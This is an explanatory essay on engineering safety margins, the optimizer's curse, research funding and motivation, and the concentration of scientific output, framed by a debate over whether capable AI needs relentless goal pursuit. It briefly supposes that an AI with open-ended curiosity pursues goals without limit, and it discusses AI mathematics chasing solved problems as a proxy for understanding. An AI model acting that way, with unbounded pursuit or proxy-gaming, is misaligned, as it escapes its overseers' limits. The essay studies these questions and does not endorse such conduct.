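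Physicists in Chicago had calculated that about 1,500 tubes would be enough. Du Pont also installed nine control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the reaction, although in theory about three were needed. These figures come from the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran the project.

Operators started the reactor in late September 1944 with 901 tubes loaded. The power rose to about 9 megawatts, then fell until the reaction stopped. Some hours later the reactor would run again, but then its power would fall again.

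John Wheeler, a physicist working with Du Pont, realized from the timing that one substance was decaying into another that absorbed neutrons. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which turns into xenon-135 within hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons about 70 times as strongly as anything scientists had measured before. It built up while the reactor ran and eventually stopped the reaction. Half of the xenon then decayed about every nine hours, until the reactor could start again.

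With 901 tubes, the reactor could run steadily at only about 3 megawatts, though Du Pont had designed it for 250. The physicists calculated that loading all 2,004 tubes would raise its steady power to 216 megawatts. About 400 tubes still had no water fittings, which workers spent December installing. The reactor reached 250 megawatts on February 4, 1945, with 2,002 tubes loaded. By then, the reaction had also destroyed some impurities that had been absorbing neutrons. At the end of the previous November, the reactor had been at only half power, although the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* has it running smoothly by that month.

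Babcock thinks that without the spare tubes, the reactor would at first have made perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of 250. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004) describes a worse possibility, that the xenon would have kept the reactor from working at all. Babcock's estimate seems more likely, since the physicists calculated that the reactor would produce some power with far fewer tubes. Even so, losing more than half the output would have seriously delayed the plutonium bomb.

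Participants remember the decision differently. Bankoff, who took part in the project, credits Hood Worthington of Du Pont with adding a third more capacity, as chemical engineers normally did. Alvin Weinberg, one of the Chicago physicists, says in the Nuclear Museum's *Alvin M. Weinberg’s Interview* that 1,500 tubes formed a circle on the face of a square-cornered block, and Du Pont filled in the corners. He recalls that the physicists didn't object much, but Atomic Archive's *Xenon Poisoning* reports that some scientists complained that the company was too cautious.

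George Graves, Du Pont's assistant technical director, usually gets the credit for the extra tubes. A colleague wrote a poem in which Graves orders the designers to "give it stuff to spare." In the Nuclear Museum's *George Graves's Interview*, Graves calls part of the story mythology. He says that the Chicago group asked for a late change that added tubes, and that Du Pont then insisted on a further 10%.

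The figures are easier to reconcile than people's recollections. The 504 extra tubes were about a third of the original 1,500, or a quarter of the total of 2,004. If Graves is right, Chicago's change had already raised the number to about 1,820, and Du Pont's 10% brought it to roughly 2,000. But Graves also uses 10% to describe the reserve of neutrons, so he may be confusing two margins.

Nobody had predicted what xenon would do, but some people had worried that the products of splitting uranium might poison the reaction. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Wheeler's Interview (1986)*, Wheeler says that questions from Graves led him to study this possibility. According to Babcock, Wheeler calculated that a product would cause serious trouble only if it absorbed neutrons about three times as strongly as any known substance. The two men looked for signs of poisoning in a smaller reactor at Oak Ridge,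 but its operators hadn't calibrated their instruments well enough. Babcock needed to stay on good terms with the operators, so he didn't press them.

When Babcock asked Du Pont's manufacturing managers for the extra tubes, he cited ordinary neutron losses. Other engineers kept adding holes for instruments, and the aluminum tubes were turning out slightly thicker than planned. He compared spare neutrons to money in the bank, which you can spend on whatever comes up. The managers were only half convinced but agreed after learning the change would take about a week.

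The extra control rods, a second safety margin, proved necessary too. The reactor held enough spare fuel to overcome the xenon. After a long shutdown the xenon was gone, and the spare fuel could make the reactor gain power much faster than its designers had expected. Three rods might not have been enough to control it.

The spare tubes are good evidence that engineers can solve a very hard problem without finding the best design or foreseeing every danger. They are much weaker evidence about restraint toward other people, because the supply of plutonium they protected went into the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki.

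### Why the best-looking design disappoints

Designers who compare many options have another reason to keep a margin. Their estimates contain errors, and the design that looks best is often one they have overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose ten designs are equally good, and an engineer's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one unit. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 units too high. The figure is 0.85 with three designs and about 2 with 30, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With a million designs, it would be nearly 5.

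*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the design with the highest estimated value is, on average, no better than its estimate. Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best design, and that estimate is right on average. Its true value can't be higher than the best design's.

In the beam example, this error can use up much of the safety margin. Suppose ten designs all have a true mean strength of 150, and the engineer's estimates have a typical error of 10. The design with the highest estimate will appear to have a mean strength of about 165, so the engineer will think its chance of failure is about 0.2% when it is really about 0.9%.

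The curse is weaker when some designs are better than others. If three designs are one unit apart in true value, the winner looks 0.54 units too good instead of 0.85. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If an engineer overestimates the strength of the steel in every design, choosing the winner adds little to the overestimate, although every design is still weaker than it looks.

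A reader of *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, compares the problem to bidding for a building contract. The lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the design with the highest one is still the best bet, though it will probably perform worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what you believed beforehand. This matters most when some estimates are less reliable than others, because a novel design with a very high but unreliable estimate may then rank below a familiar one.

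Ben-Haim questions where engineers would get the probabilities for this. He suggests setting a required performance and choosing the design that can tolerate the largest error and still meet it. Suppose a beam needs a strength of 120. One design has an estimated strength of 170 with a typical error of 25, so it would still be strong enough if the estimate were too high by 2 typical errors. Another has an estimated strength of 150 with a typical error of 10, so its estimate could be too high by 3. Ben-Haim would choose the second, even though its estimated strength is lower.

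A machine could reduce the optimizer's curse by making better estimates, but it could also compare far more designs, which would make the curse worse. Whether its chosen designs fell short of their estimates by more or less than a human engineer's would depend on which ability improved faster.

### Designs tuned to expected shocks

In a 1999 paper on what they called "highly optimized tolerance," the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle studied what happens when a designer optimizes against familiar dangers. They imagined a forest where sparks fall more often in some places than in others, and where a spark burns every tree it can reach. The planner arranges empty strips as firebreaks to save as much timber as possible.

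In a simplified example with invented numbers, a planner has 1,000 trees in a row and can make ten firebreaks. According to records, 99% of sparks land in the western half. The planner could space the breaks evenly, or use them to divide the western half into ten blocks of 50 trees and leave the 500 eastern trees as a single block.

| Where sparks land | Average loss with even breaks | Average loss with tuned breaks |
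|---|---|---|
| 99% in the west | 91 trees | 55 trees |
| Half in the west, half in the east | 91 trees | 275 trees |

The tuned forest does better as long as the records are a good guide. If the weather changes, it loses three times as much as the evenly divided one. Carlson and Doyle found that optimized forests in their model held much more timber than random ones but were very fragile when sparks fell in unexpected places. Fire sizes in the optimized forests also had a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few huge fires caused much of the damage.

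Du Pont's spare tubes worked more like the evenly spaced breaks. They weren't the cheapest protection against any particular danger, so they could help with one nobody had identified.

### How engineers use up their margins

Safety margins are compatible with optimization. Committees that write building codes calculate the reliability they want and choose safety factors to match. Once the rules fix a margin, designers may optimize very hard within it.

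Aircraft are the best example of designing close to the minimum required strength, because every extra kilogram increases fuel use for decades. Designers remove material until a wing only just meets the requirement, which is to withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. In a 1995 test, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke, at 154% of the largest expected load. The wing of an Airbus A380 broke just short of 150% in 2006, and Airbus had to strengthen it. But these engineers can change only the aircraft, and a regulator checks the result.

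Pressure to save time or money can also wear away a safety margin, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the erosion reached a full radius, so NASA managers claimed a safety factor of three.

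Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, pointed out that the designers hadn't meant the O-rings to erode at all. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because something is happening that the engineers don't understand.

NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned fifteen for 1986. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching if the O-rings that sealed the booster joints were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was below freezing. NASA managers challenged the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. In a private discussion, a Thiokol manager told the company's head of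 engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then approved the launch. A booster joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that over several years the managers and engineers had examined each new sign of damage, decided it was acceptable, and then used it as the baseline for judging the next one. In her account, the managers hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If she is right, better people might have made the same mistake.

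At Hanford, Babcock had only to persuade his managers that the reactor might need more tubes. Thiokol's engineers said afterward that NASA had expected them to prove the launch was unsafe, and they didn't have the data to prove it.

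## Curiosity-driven and targeted research compared

NASA's managers had a launch schedule to keep, but many scientists have no such target and just want to know how something works. Ngo's view predicts that such scientists made many important discoveries, while Yudkowsky's predicts that the best work shows persistence, whatever prompted the work. Researchers who compared curiosity-driven and targeted work have mostly measured how much freedom scientists had or what they were looking for, and seldom how hard they pursued it.

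### Freedom to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the U.S. National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he had no results when the grant ran out. Within four years he had good evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

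*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether scientists explore more when they are penalized less for failure. It examined biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organization that funds people rather than projects. Its awards usually lasted five years, and the scientists were free to change direction. A typical NIH grant lasted three years, paid for a specified project, and was hard to renew after a failure. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe they will not be punished for short-term failure.

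The three economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed outside grants, especially from the NIH. They dropped people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 Hughes scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists. For most results, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

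| Type of paper | Hughes scientists compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the most cited 5% in the life sciences | 55% more |
| Among the most cited 1% | 97% more |
| Cited less than anything the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The Hughes scientists also moved further from their earlier topics. The gap in output took four or five years to appear, so a funder who judged them after three years would have seen no benefit.

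The study's main weakness is that the institute didn't choose its scientists at random. If the committee was simply good at spotting talent, that would explain the extra successes but not the extra failures. However, it may have been good at spotting people who were about to take risks. The Hughes scientists also had more money, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that those scientists published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants.

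The institute was patient but eventually expected results. It ended about 15% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second, and a scientist's recent record clearly affected the decision only at the second. The findings are good evidence for giving able scientists time to fail. They are much weaker evidence that discovery comes from people who don't push very hard, since a scientist with five free years can spend them working obsessively. Capecchi, who had no such freedom, risked his laboratory on one result.

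### Hard work and rivalry

Robert Helmreich, Janet Spence and colleagues (1980) measured motives more directly. They gave academic psychologists a questionnaire and compared the answers with how often other researchers cited each psychologist's work. Those who liked working hard and preferred difficult tasks tended to have more citations, while those who most wanted to beat other people tended to have fewer.

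An analysis of survey answers found that psychologists with "Type A" behavior, a hurried and hard-driving style, published more and had more citations. A follow-up, *Making it without losing it*, reanalyzed the answers and separated two parts of the trait. Striving for achievement was associated with more publications and citations, but impatience and irritability were not.

Correlations like these can't show what causes what. Success may make people enjoy their work, and people who are falling behind may become more competitive. The subjects were also all psychologists, and rivalry may matter more in a race for one prize. Guillemin and Schally, who competed for years over brain hormones and both won a Nobel Prize for that work, don't fit the pattern. Still, the surveys suggest that a scientist can be very driven without much wish to defeat anyone. That supports Yudkowsky's point about persistence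 and Ngo's hope that skill at science can come without a strong appetite for power.

### Where useful inventions come from

In the 1960s two American agencies studied how much basic research contributes to new technology, and they got nearly opposite answers. The first was the Department of Defense, whose final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons and other military systems. Teams of specialists identified 710 advances, or "events", that made these systems better than their predecessors, and traced them back to the people who first had the idea and tested it.

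Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in 1967 that a recognized defense need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

But the teams counted only work done since the Second World War, so the physicists who developed quantum mechanics in the 1920s got no credit for modern electronics. Sherwin and Isenson said their results didn't cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought such science mostly reaches engineers in condensed form, as an established theory or a textbook. The final report adds that people who wanted a smaller amplifier but knew no wave mechanics would hardly have invented the transistor.

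The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, responded with a study called TRACES (1968). TRACES examined the history of five innovations, including the videotape recorder and the contraceptive pill, without Hindsight's 20-year limit. It attributed about 70% of the important events to research with no particular use in mind, 20% to research aimed at a use, and 10% to development.

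Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of time window. In the TRACES data, 70% of the research with no particular use in mind took place at least 20 years before the innovation appeared, compared with 38% of the research aimed at a use. If we assume that all the development work was recent, we can estimate what TRACES would have found with a 20-year limit.

| Type of work | All events, out of 100 | Events in the last 20 years |
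|---|---|---|
| No particular use in mind | 70 | 21 |
| Aimed at a use | 20 | 12 |
| Development | 10 | 10 |
| Share with no particular use in mind | 70% | 49% |

The shorter window removes 49 of the 70 curiosity-driven events, but the remaining 21 are still about half of the events in that window, far above 0.3%. Other differences in method must explain the rest of the gap. Hindsight covered upgrades to existing weapons, which rely more on known science than new inventions do. Its teams also classed research by who organized it, so a curious scientist in a military program could count as directed. TRACES let each team classify its own events, which may have inflated the share of basic research.

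Each agency reached the conclusion that suited its budget. Lane's *Project Hindsight Versus Traces* (2023) accuses the National Science Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit Hindsight. But both Hindsight and Traces began with successful products and worked backward, so they didn't count the research that led nowhere and can't show which kind of research achieves more for the money.

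People with no practical aim did much of the work behind the TRACES innovations, so the two studies rule out the extreme result that would have counted heavily against Ngo. The studies also suggest that targeted work is very good at improving something scientists already understand in principle, as they did the bomb when Groves took over the project.

Some of the most useful research is neither curiosity-driven nor targeted. Hindsight found that many of the weapons it studied relied on information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of the research behind these wasn't tied to a particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding engineers back.

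The Hindsight teams also looked at a sample of important ideas from outside the circle of recognized experts. In each case, the researcher's peers disagreed about whether the approach had merit, and the researcher left the group and found new funding. These researchers were persistent, as Yudkowsky would predict, but they also needed a second funder, which is easier to find in Polanyi's decentralized system than under a single director.

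### A robot in a maze

Computer scientists can rerun a search under different rules, which historians can't do with twentieth-century research funding. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved simple programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze. A computer tried many programs, kept the ones with the best scores, made slightly altered copies of them, and repeated the process.

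The obvious score is how close the robot ends up to the exit, but in a "deceptive" maze this score misdirects the search. Suppose the exit is one meter behind a long wall. A robot that drives up to the wall and stops scores very well, while one that turns back toward the open passage scores badly, even though it has made a better start on the route to the exit. The search therefore keeps selecting robots that stop at the wall.

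Lehman and Stanley's alternative, "novelty search", ignores the exit. It rewards a robot for finishing somewhere that earlier robots did not:

novelty = average distance to the finishing points of the most similar robots

The robot scores 3 if the three nearest finishing points are 2, 3 and 4 meters away, and 0.1 if they are all 10 centimeters away. Once many robots have finished at the wall, finishing there scores almost nothing, so the search favors robots that finish elsewhere.

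| How the computer chose programs | Successful runs in the hard maze, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 3 |
| At random | 4 |
| Novelty | 39 |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress did no better than choosing at random. Novelty search and rewarding progress both always solved an easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 tries on average, while rewarding progress needed about 56,000.

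In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley conclude that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a measure of progress toward it will help. Someone who wanted to build a computer in 1850 would have had little reason to study the behavior of electrons, though doing so turned out to be a step toward one.

Novelty search fails under several conditions. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the maze's outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering across the empty space outside. Novelty search then failed almost every time and did no better than search guided by the progress score. It had worked in the closed maze partly because the walls limited where robots could go.

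Rewarding novelty also depends on having a short description of behavior. Two numbers are enough to record where a robot finishes, and if each can take 30 values, there are 900 places to try. Ten such numbers would give about 600 trillion combinations. A person therefore has to choose which differences count as new. A chemist who rewarded every new arrangement of atoms would never find a drug, because there are too many arrangements to try.

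When a task isn't very deceptive, pursuing the goal directly usually works better than searching for novelty. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student coursework paper, rewarding progress beat novelty search by a wide margin in every test with a simulated walker. This is weak evidence, especially since Lehman and Stanley had earlier got better walkers with novelty search, but it shows how much the result can depend on the set-up.

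The maze experiments are also less of a problem for Yudkowsky than they may seem. The program that failed only pursued a higher score. It had no model of the maze, so it couldn't predict that moving away from the exit would help later. A good planner with a map would walk around the wall. But scientists starting on a hard problem don't have a map, and a planner that knew it lacked one would have a reason to spend some time exploring.

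Novelty search isn't mild either, because it has no threshold at which a result is new enough, so it continues until somebody stops it. The robots outside the wall are an example of curiosity with no limit on its scope.

### Seven years on one theorem

Andrew Wiles first read about Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book when he was ten. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 300 years, and hardly anyone needed a proof for a practical purpose.

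As a graduate student in the 1970s, Wiles put the theorem aside because he saw no promising way to attack it. He worked instead on elliptic curves, a family of equations with no obvious connection to the theorem. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a 1950s conjecture about elliptic curves. Wiles then dropped all unrelated research and worked on the theorem in secret for seven years. He announced a proof in June 1993, but a referee found a serious gap, and Wiles spent more than a year repairing it with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

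Curiosity and relentlessness can go together, as they did in Andrew Wiles. He chose to work on Fermat's Last Theorem because he loved the problem, then pursued a proof as doggedly as anyone in the Manhattan Project pursued the bomb. How hard people try is separate from what they are trying to achieve, and studies of funding or motivation can easily confuse the two.

Wiles's route to the proof also fits Lehman and Stanley's lesson. Most of the mathematicians who developed the theory of elliptic curves weren't thinking about Fermat, and someone determined to prove the theorem in 1950 wouldn't have known to look there. Wiles spent years working directly on the proof, but he relied on a theory that came from largely undirected work.

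He was probably harmless more because of what he wanted than because of any lack of effort. He needed few resources, and nobody else stood in his way. He also had a clear place to stop, since a correct proof of one theorem would satisfy him, whereas someone who wants to understand mathematics is never finished. In that respect, a machine with a narrow target may be safer than one with general curiosity, the sort of open-ended desire that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about.

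### When solving and understanding come apart

Until recently, solving a famous mathematical problem nearly always took new ideas, so mathematicians had little reason to distinguish between wanting an answer and wanting to understand it. AI has changed that. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, in September 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids.

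The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution began a long process in which mathematicians discussed it, simplified it and eventually put it in a textbook. The medallists complain that AI companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. This is another example of Goodhart's law, since solved problems were a good measure of understanding until companies began to aim at them directly.

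Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack understanding don't know which questions to ask to get the answers they need.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but it also drew objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. They already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. The computational biologist Lior Pachter doubts that the profession has lived up to its stated goal. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*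 (2026), he argues that if mathematicians really put understanding first, they would have taken much better care of their students and ideas.

Pachter's complaint is a reason for caution about the whole comparison, since scientists who describe themselves as curious may also want prizes and jobs. The medallists' main point still stands. The recent AI proofs show that a system can answer very hard mathematical questions without giving people the understanding that used to come with the answers. Curiosity may have been how humans reached those answers, rather than something the problems required.

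It would also be difficult to train a machine to want understanding rather than just to solve problems. Developers can score problem solving reliably when a computer can check the proof, but to score insight they would have to rely on people's opinions of the machine's explanations. That reliance was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking science would be harder to make safe than mathematics.

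## How much science depends on a few exceptional researchers

Wiles, Capecchi and Schally each pursued one result with unusual determination, but they are famous, and most scientists never achieve anything comparable. If nearly every important advance comes from a few people with exceptional ability and drive, ordinary effort may not be enough to solve hard problems. In that case, a machine that pursued its goals as mildly as an average researcher would be safe but not very useful.

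### How uneven scientific output is

In the 1920s the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers each author had written, using an index of chemistry papers and a set of tables on physics. Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, found that the number of authors falls roughly with the square of the number of papers:

authors with n papers ≈ authors with one paper ÷ n²

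The best-fitting exponent was 2.02 for physics and 1.89 for chemistry. *Lotka's law*, a dictionary entry (Black, 2004), gives it as "often nearly 2".

If 1,000 people in a field have written exactly one paper, about 250 have written two and about 10 have written ten. You would need ten such fields to find one person with 100. If nobody writes more than 100, the 6% of authors with at least ten papers produce about 45% of all the papers.

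A scientist could reach the top of this distribution through ability, effort, luck or accumulated advantage, in which early success brings the money, helpers and reputation that make later success easier. Only effort bears directly on whether hard problems require the relentless pursuit of a goal. Lotka counted papers rather than breakthroughs, and his counts can't separate the effects of these four factors.

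### Eight steps multiplied together

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, collected publication and patent records from research laboratories. In 1957 he reported that output roughly follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a blog post by an ecologist, describes one of his explanations. To publish a paper, a researcher has to

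1. think of a good problem,
2. be able to work on it,
3. recognize a worthwhile result,
4. decide when to stop and write it up,
5. write adequately,
6. learn from criticism,
7. be determined enough to submit the paper, and
8. persist in making any changes the journal wants.

Shockley treated publishing a paper as eight steps and multiplied the chances of getting through each one, because a researcher who fails at any step publishes nothing. In his model, someone who is 50% better than average at every step publishes about 26 times as much as the average researcher (1.5⁸).

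| Researcher | Output compared with average |
|---|---|
| 10% better at every step | 2.1 times |
| 20% better at every step | 4.3 times |
| 50% better at every step | 26 times |
| Ten times better at one step, average at the rest | 10 times |
| 50% better at seven steps, a tenth as good at the eighth | 1.7 times |

A researcher can therefore produce vastly more than others by being fairly good at all eight skills, without being exceptional at any of them, though that combination is rare. One reader of the post pointed out that if the skills are unrelated, only about one researcher in 256 is above average at all eight.

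Persistence matters in this model, especially in the last two steps, but so does knowing when to stop. A researcher who could never leave a result alone would publish very little, however brilliant the work. Another reader wanted to add the ability to abandon a project that won't work. Knowing when to stop and when to abandon a project are skills of mild optimization, though someone might use them to pursue a relentless ambition to publish as much as possible.

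Long hours alone can't explain a 26-fold gap. A person who works 80 hours a week has only twice as much time as one who works 40, so effort would have to improve several steps at once to have such a large effect. Collaboration also reduces the need for one person to be good at everything, since a poor writer can work with a good one.

Shockley's model fits the shape of the data, but other processes produce similar shapes, so the model shows only that a heavy tail can arise without extreme drive.

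### A lasting personal factor and a lot of luck

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years, mainly for 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of the papers they published, from first to last. For someone who writes 50 papers, each has a 2% chance of being the most cited. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

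Their model of a paper's impact has two parts:

impact = Q × p

Q is a personal factor that stays roughly constant throughout a scientist's career. The other factor, p, is the luck of the project, which every scientist draws from the same distribution. A very influential paper usually needs both a high Q and a high p.

Luck varies much more than Q. In the fitted model, one standard deviation of luck multiplies a paper's citations by about 2.6, compared with about 1.6 for one standard deviation of Q. On a logarithmic scale, luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in citations between papers.

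In the model, writing more papers also helps little. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, and writing another 100 would raise that by only about seven. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers gets about 250 citations, and writing another 100 adds a little over 50. In both cases, doubling the number of papers raises the top citation count by only 20% to 25%. When Sinatra and colleagues ranked physicists by several measures, Q was the best at picking out Nobel laureates and the number of papers was the worst.

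But a high Q could come from working unusually hard on every paper, as well as from great talent, excellent training or a famous employer. Sinatra and colleagues looked for a simple explanation of why Q differs between scientists and didn't find one. What they call luck could also include effort, if a scientist tries much harder on some papers than on others.

The physicists' papers didn't get steadily better just before their breakthroughs, and they didn't stay better afterward. This is evidence against the idea that scientists gradually work their way up to their best result, but published papers wouldn't show gradual progress by someone like Wiles, who kept his work on Fermat's Last Theorem secret until he had a proof. The main sample also leaves out people who quit physics early, so it probably understates how much scientists differ.

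### How success leads to more success

Accumulated advantage can produce a heavy tail even among people of equal ability. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed mathematically that when past success makes further success more likely, the resulting distribution can follow Lotka's inverse-square law.

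Suppose two equally good researchers have written one paper each. They will write 100 more between them, and each one's chance of writing the next paper equals their share of the papers so far. Whoever writes the first of the 100 therefore has a two-thirds chance of writing the second. There is about a 50% chance that one of them will write at least 75 of the 100. If a fair coin toss decided who wrote each paper instead, that chance would be less than one in a million.

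Credit can accumulate in the same way. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. His own paper on it is an example. He later admitted that he had relied so heavily on interviews and other material from Harriet Zuckerman, a younger sociologist, that she should have been a coauthor.

The physicists' careers suggest a limit to accumulated advantage. If fame alone attracted citations, a successful scientist's later papers should be cited more than the early ones. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 823 careers and found that for 95% of them, any change in Q was no larger than chance would produce. But the most successful physicists' yearly output nearly tripled over their careers, so accumulated advantage may work mainly by helping people write more papers. The comparison would also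 miss a lasting advantage, such as starting out at a prestigious university, because it would raise Q in both halves of a career.

### What happens when a star dies

If science depends heavily on particular people, it should suffer when they die. Unexpected deaths offer a rare test of this, because they remove a star for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) compared coauthors of 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly with similar scientists whose star coauthors had lived. After the deaths, the coauthors' output, measured with more weight on papers in frequently cited journals, fell by 5% to 8% relative to the comparison group and didn't recover. The loss is surprisingly large, given that the typical coauthor had written only one paper with the star.

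The coauthors might have lost a powerful patron or a source of ideas. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that patronage mattered. Losses were no greater when the star had recently sat on a government funding panel, and the star's former students did no worse than other coauthors. But coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost about 12% of their output, and coauthors of heavily cited stars lost more than coauthors of less cited ones. The amount of grant money the star had won made no clear difference. The loss of ideas therefore seems the better explanation, although the economists couldn't rule out the loss of the star's influence over journals.

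A field can recover from the death of a star researcher even when the star's collaborators publish less. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed the narrow specialties of 452 stars who died while still active. Relative to similar specialties, the number of papers by the stars' collaborators fell by about 21%, while the number by everyone else rose by about 9%. Papers by non-collaborators were more numerous and kept increasing, so they made up for the whole loss within five years.

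Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the specialty before. They tackled its mainstream questions using more recent ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

These newcomers had apparently stayed away because of the star's reputation. Few of the 452 stars could have blocked anyone directly, since only three had sat on a government funding panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. Newcomers arrived mainly after the deaths of the most accomplished stars. Fewer seemed to arrive where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels or held much of the grant money, but some of these differences could be due to chance.

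Yudkowsky's view suggests that people who are very good at science should also be good at gaining influence. These stars did have influence, but much of it seems to have come from being admired in a small specialty, and there is little sign that they used official positions to keep others out.

The deaths don't show that the stars were replaceable. The stars died at an average age of 61, after most of their major discoveries, so we can't infer from the comparison what their fields would have been like if they had never lived. The newcomers wrote more papers in the star's specialty and fewer elsewhere, and their total output didn't increase.

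### Discoveries made more than once

The best evidence that breakthroughs don't depend on particular people is that different people often make the same breakthrough independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. Merton noted that many others had reached this conclusion independently.

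Merton went further and claimed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so the ones that need explaining are those made only once. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century scientist who left many results unpublished. Others later rediscovered them without knowing about his work.

Merton still had a place for the genius, whom he called "merely an efficient source of insight" (quoted in Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine*). His example was Lord Kelvin, who made at least 32 discoveries that were also made by about 30 other scientists, some great and some merely good. Duplicating those discoveries took many people, but none of them had to match Kelvin's output alone.

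In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million papers for multiple discoveries, cases where more than one paper makes the same breakthrough. They selected 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one breakthrough, and concluded that multiple discoveries do occur.

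Two papers can replace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, though. Among the papers that scored highest for displacement, 38% weren't in the same field as the work they displaced. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that a single missing citation can move this score from one end of its scale to the other. The method may count false simultaneous discoveries, and it may also miss real ones when one of the papers cites the other.

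One of Li and colleagues' examples is also doubtful. They count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent discoverers of DNA's double helix, but James Watson and Francis Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. A better example is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who separately proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in formal logic.

Even a long list of genuine multiples doesn't show how many discoveries were missed. Suppose that each discovery within reach has one independent finder on average, and that the actual number varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution. Multiples would then be common, because 26% of these discoveries would have two or more finders. Another 37% would have one finder, but nobody would make the remaining 37%.

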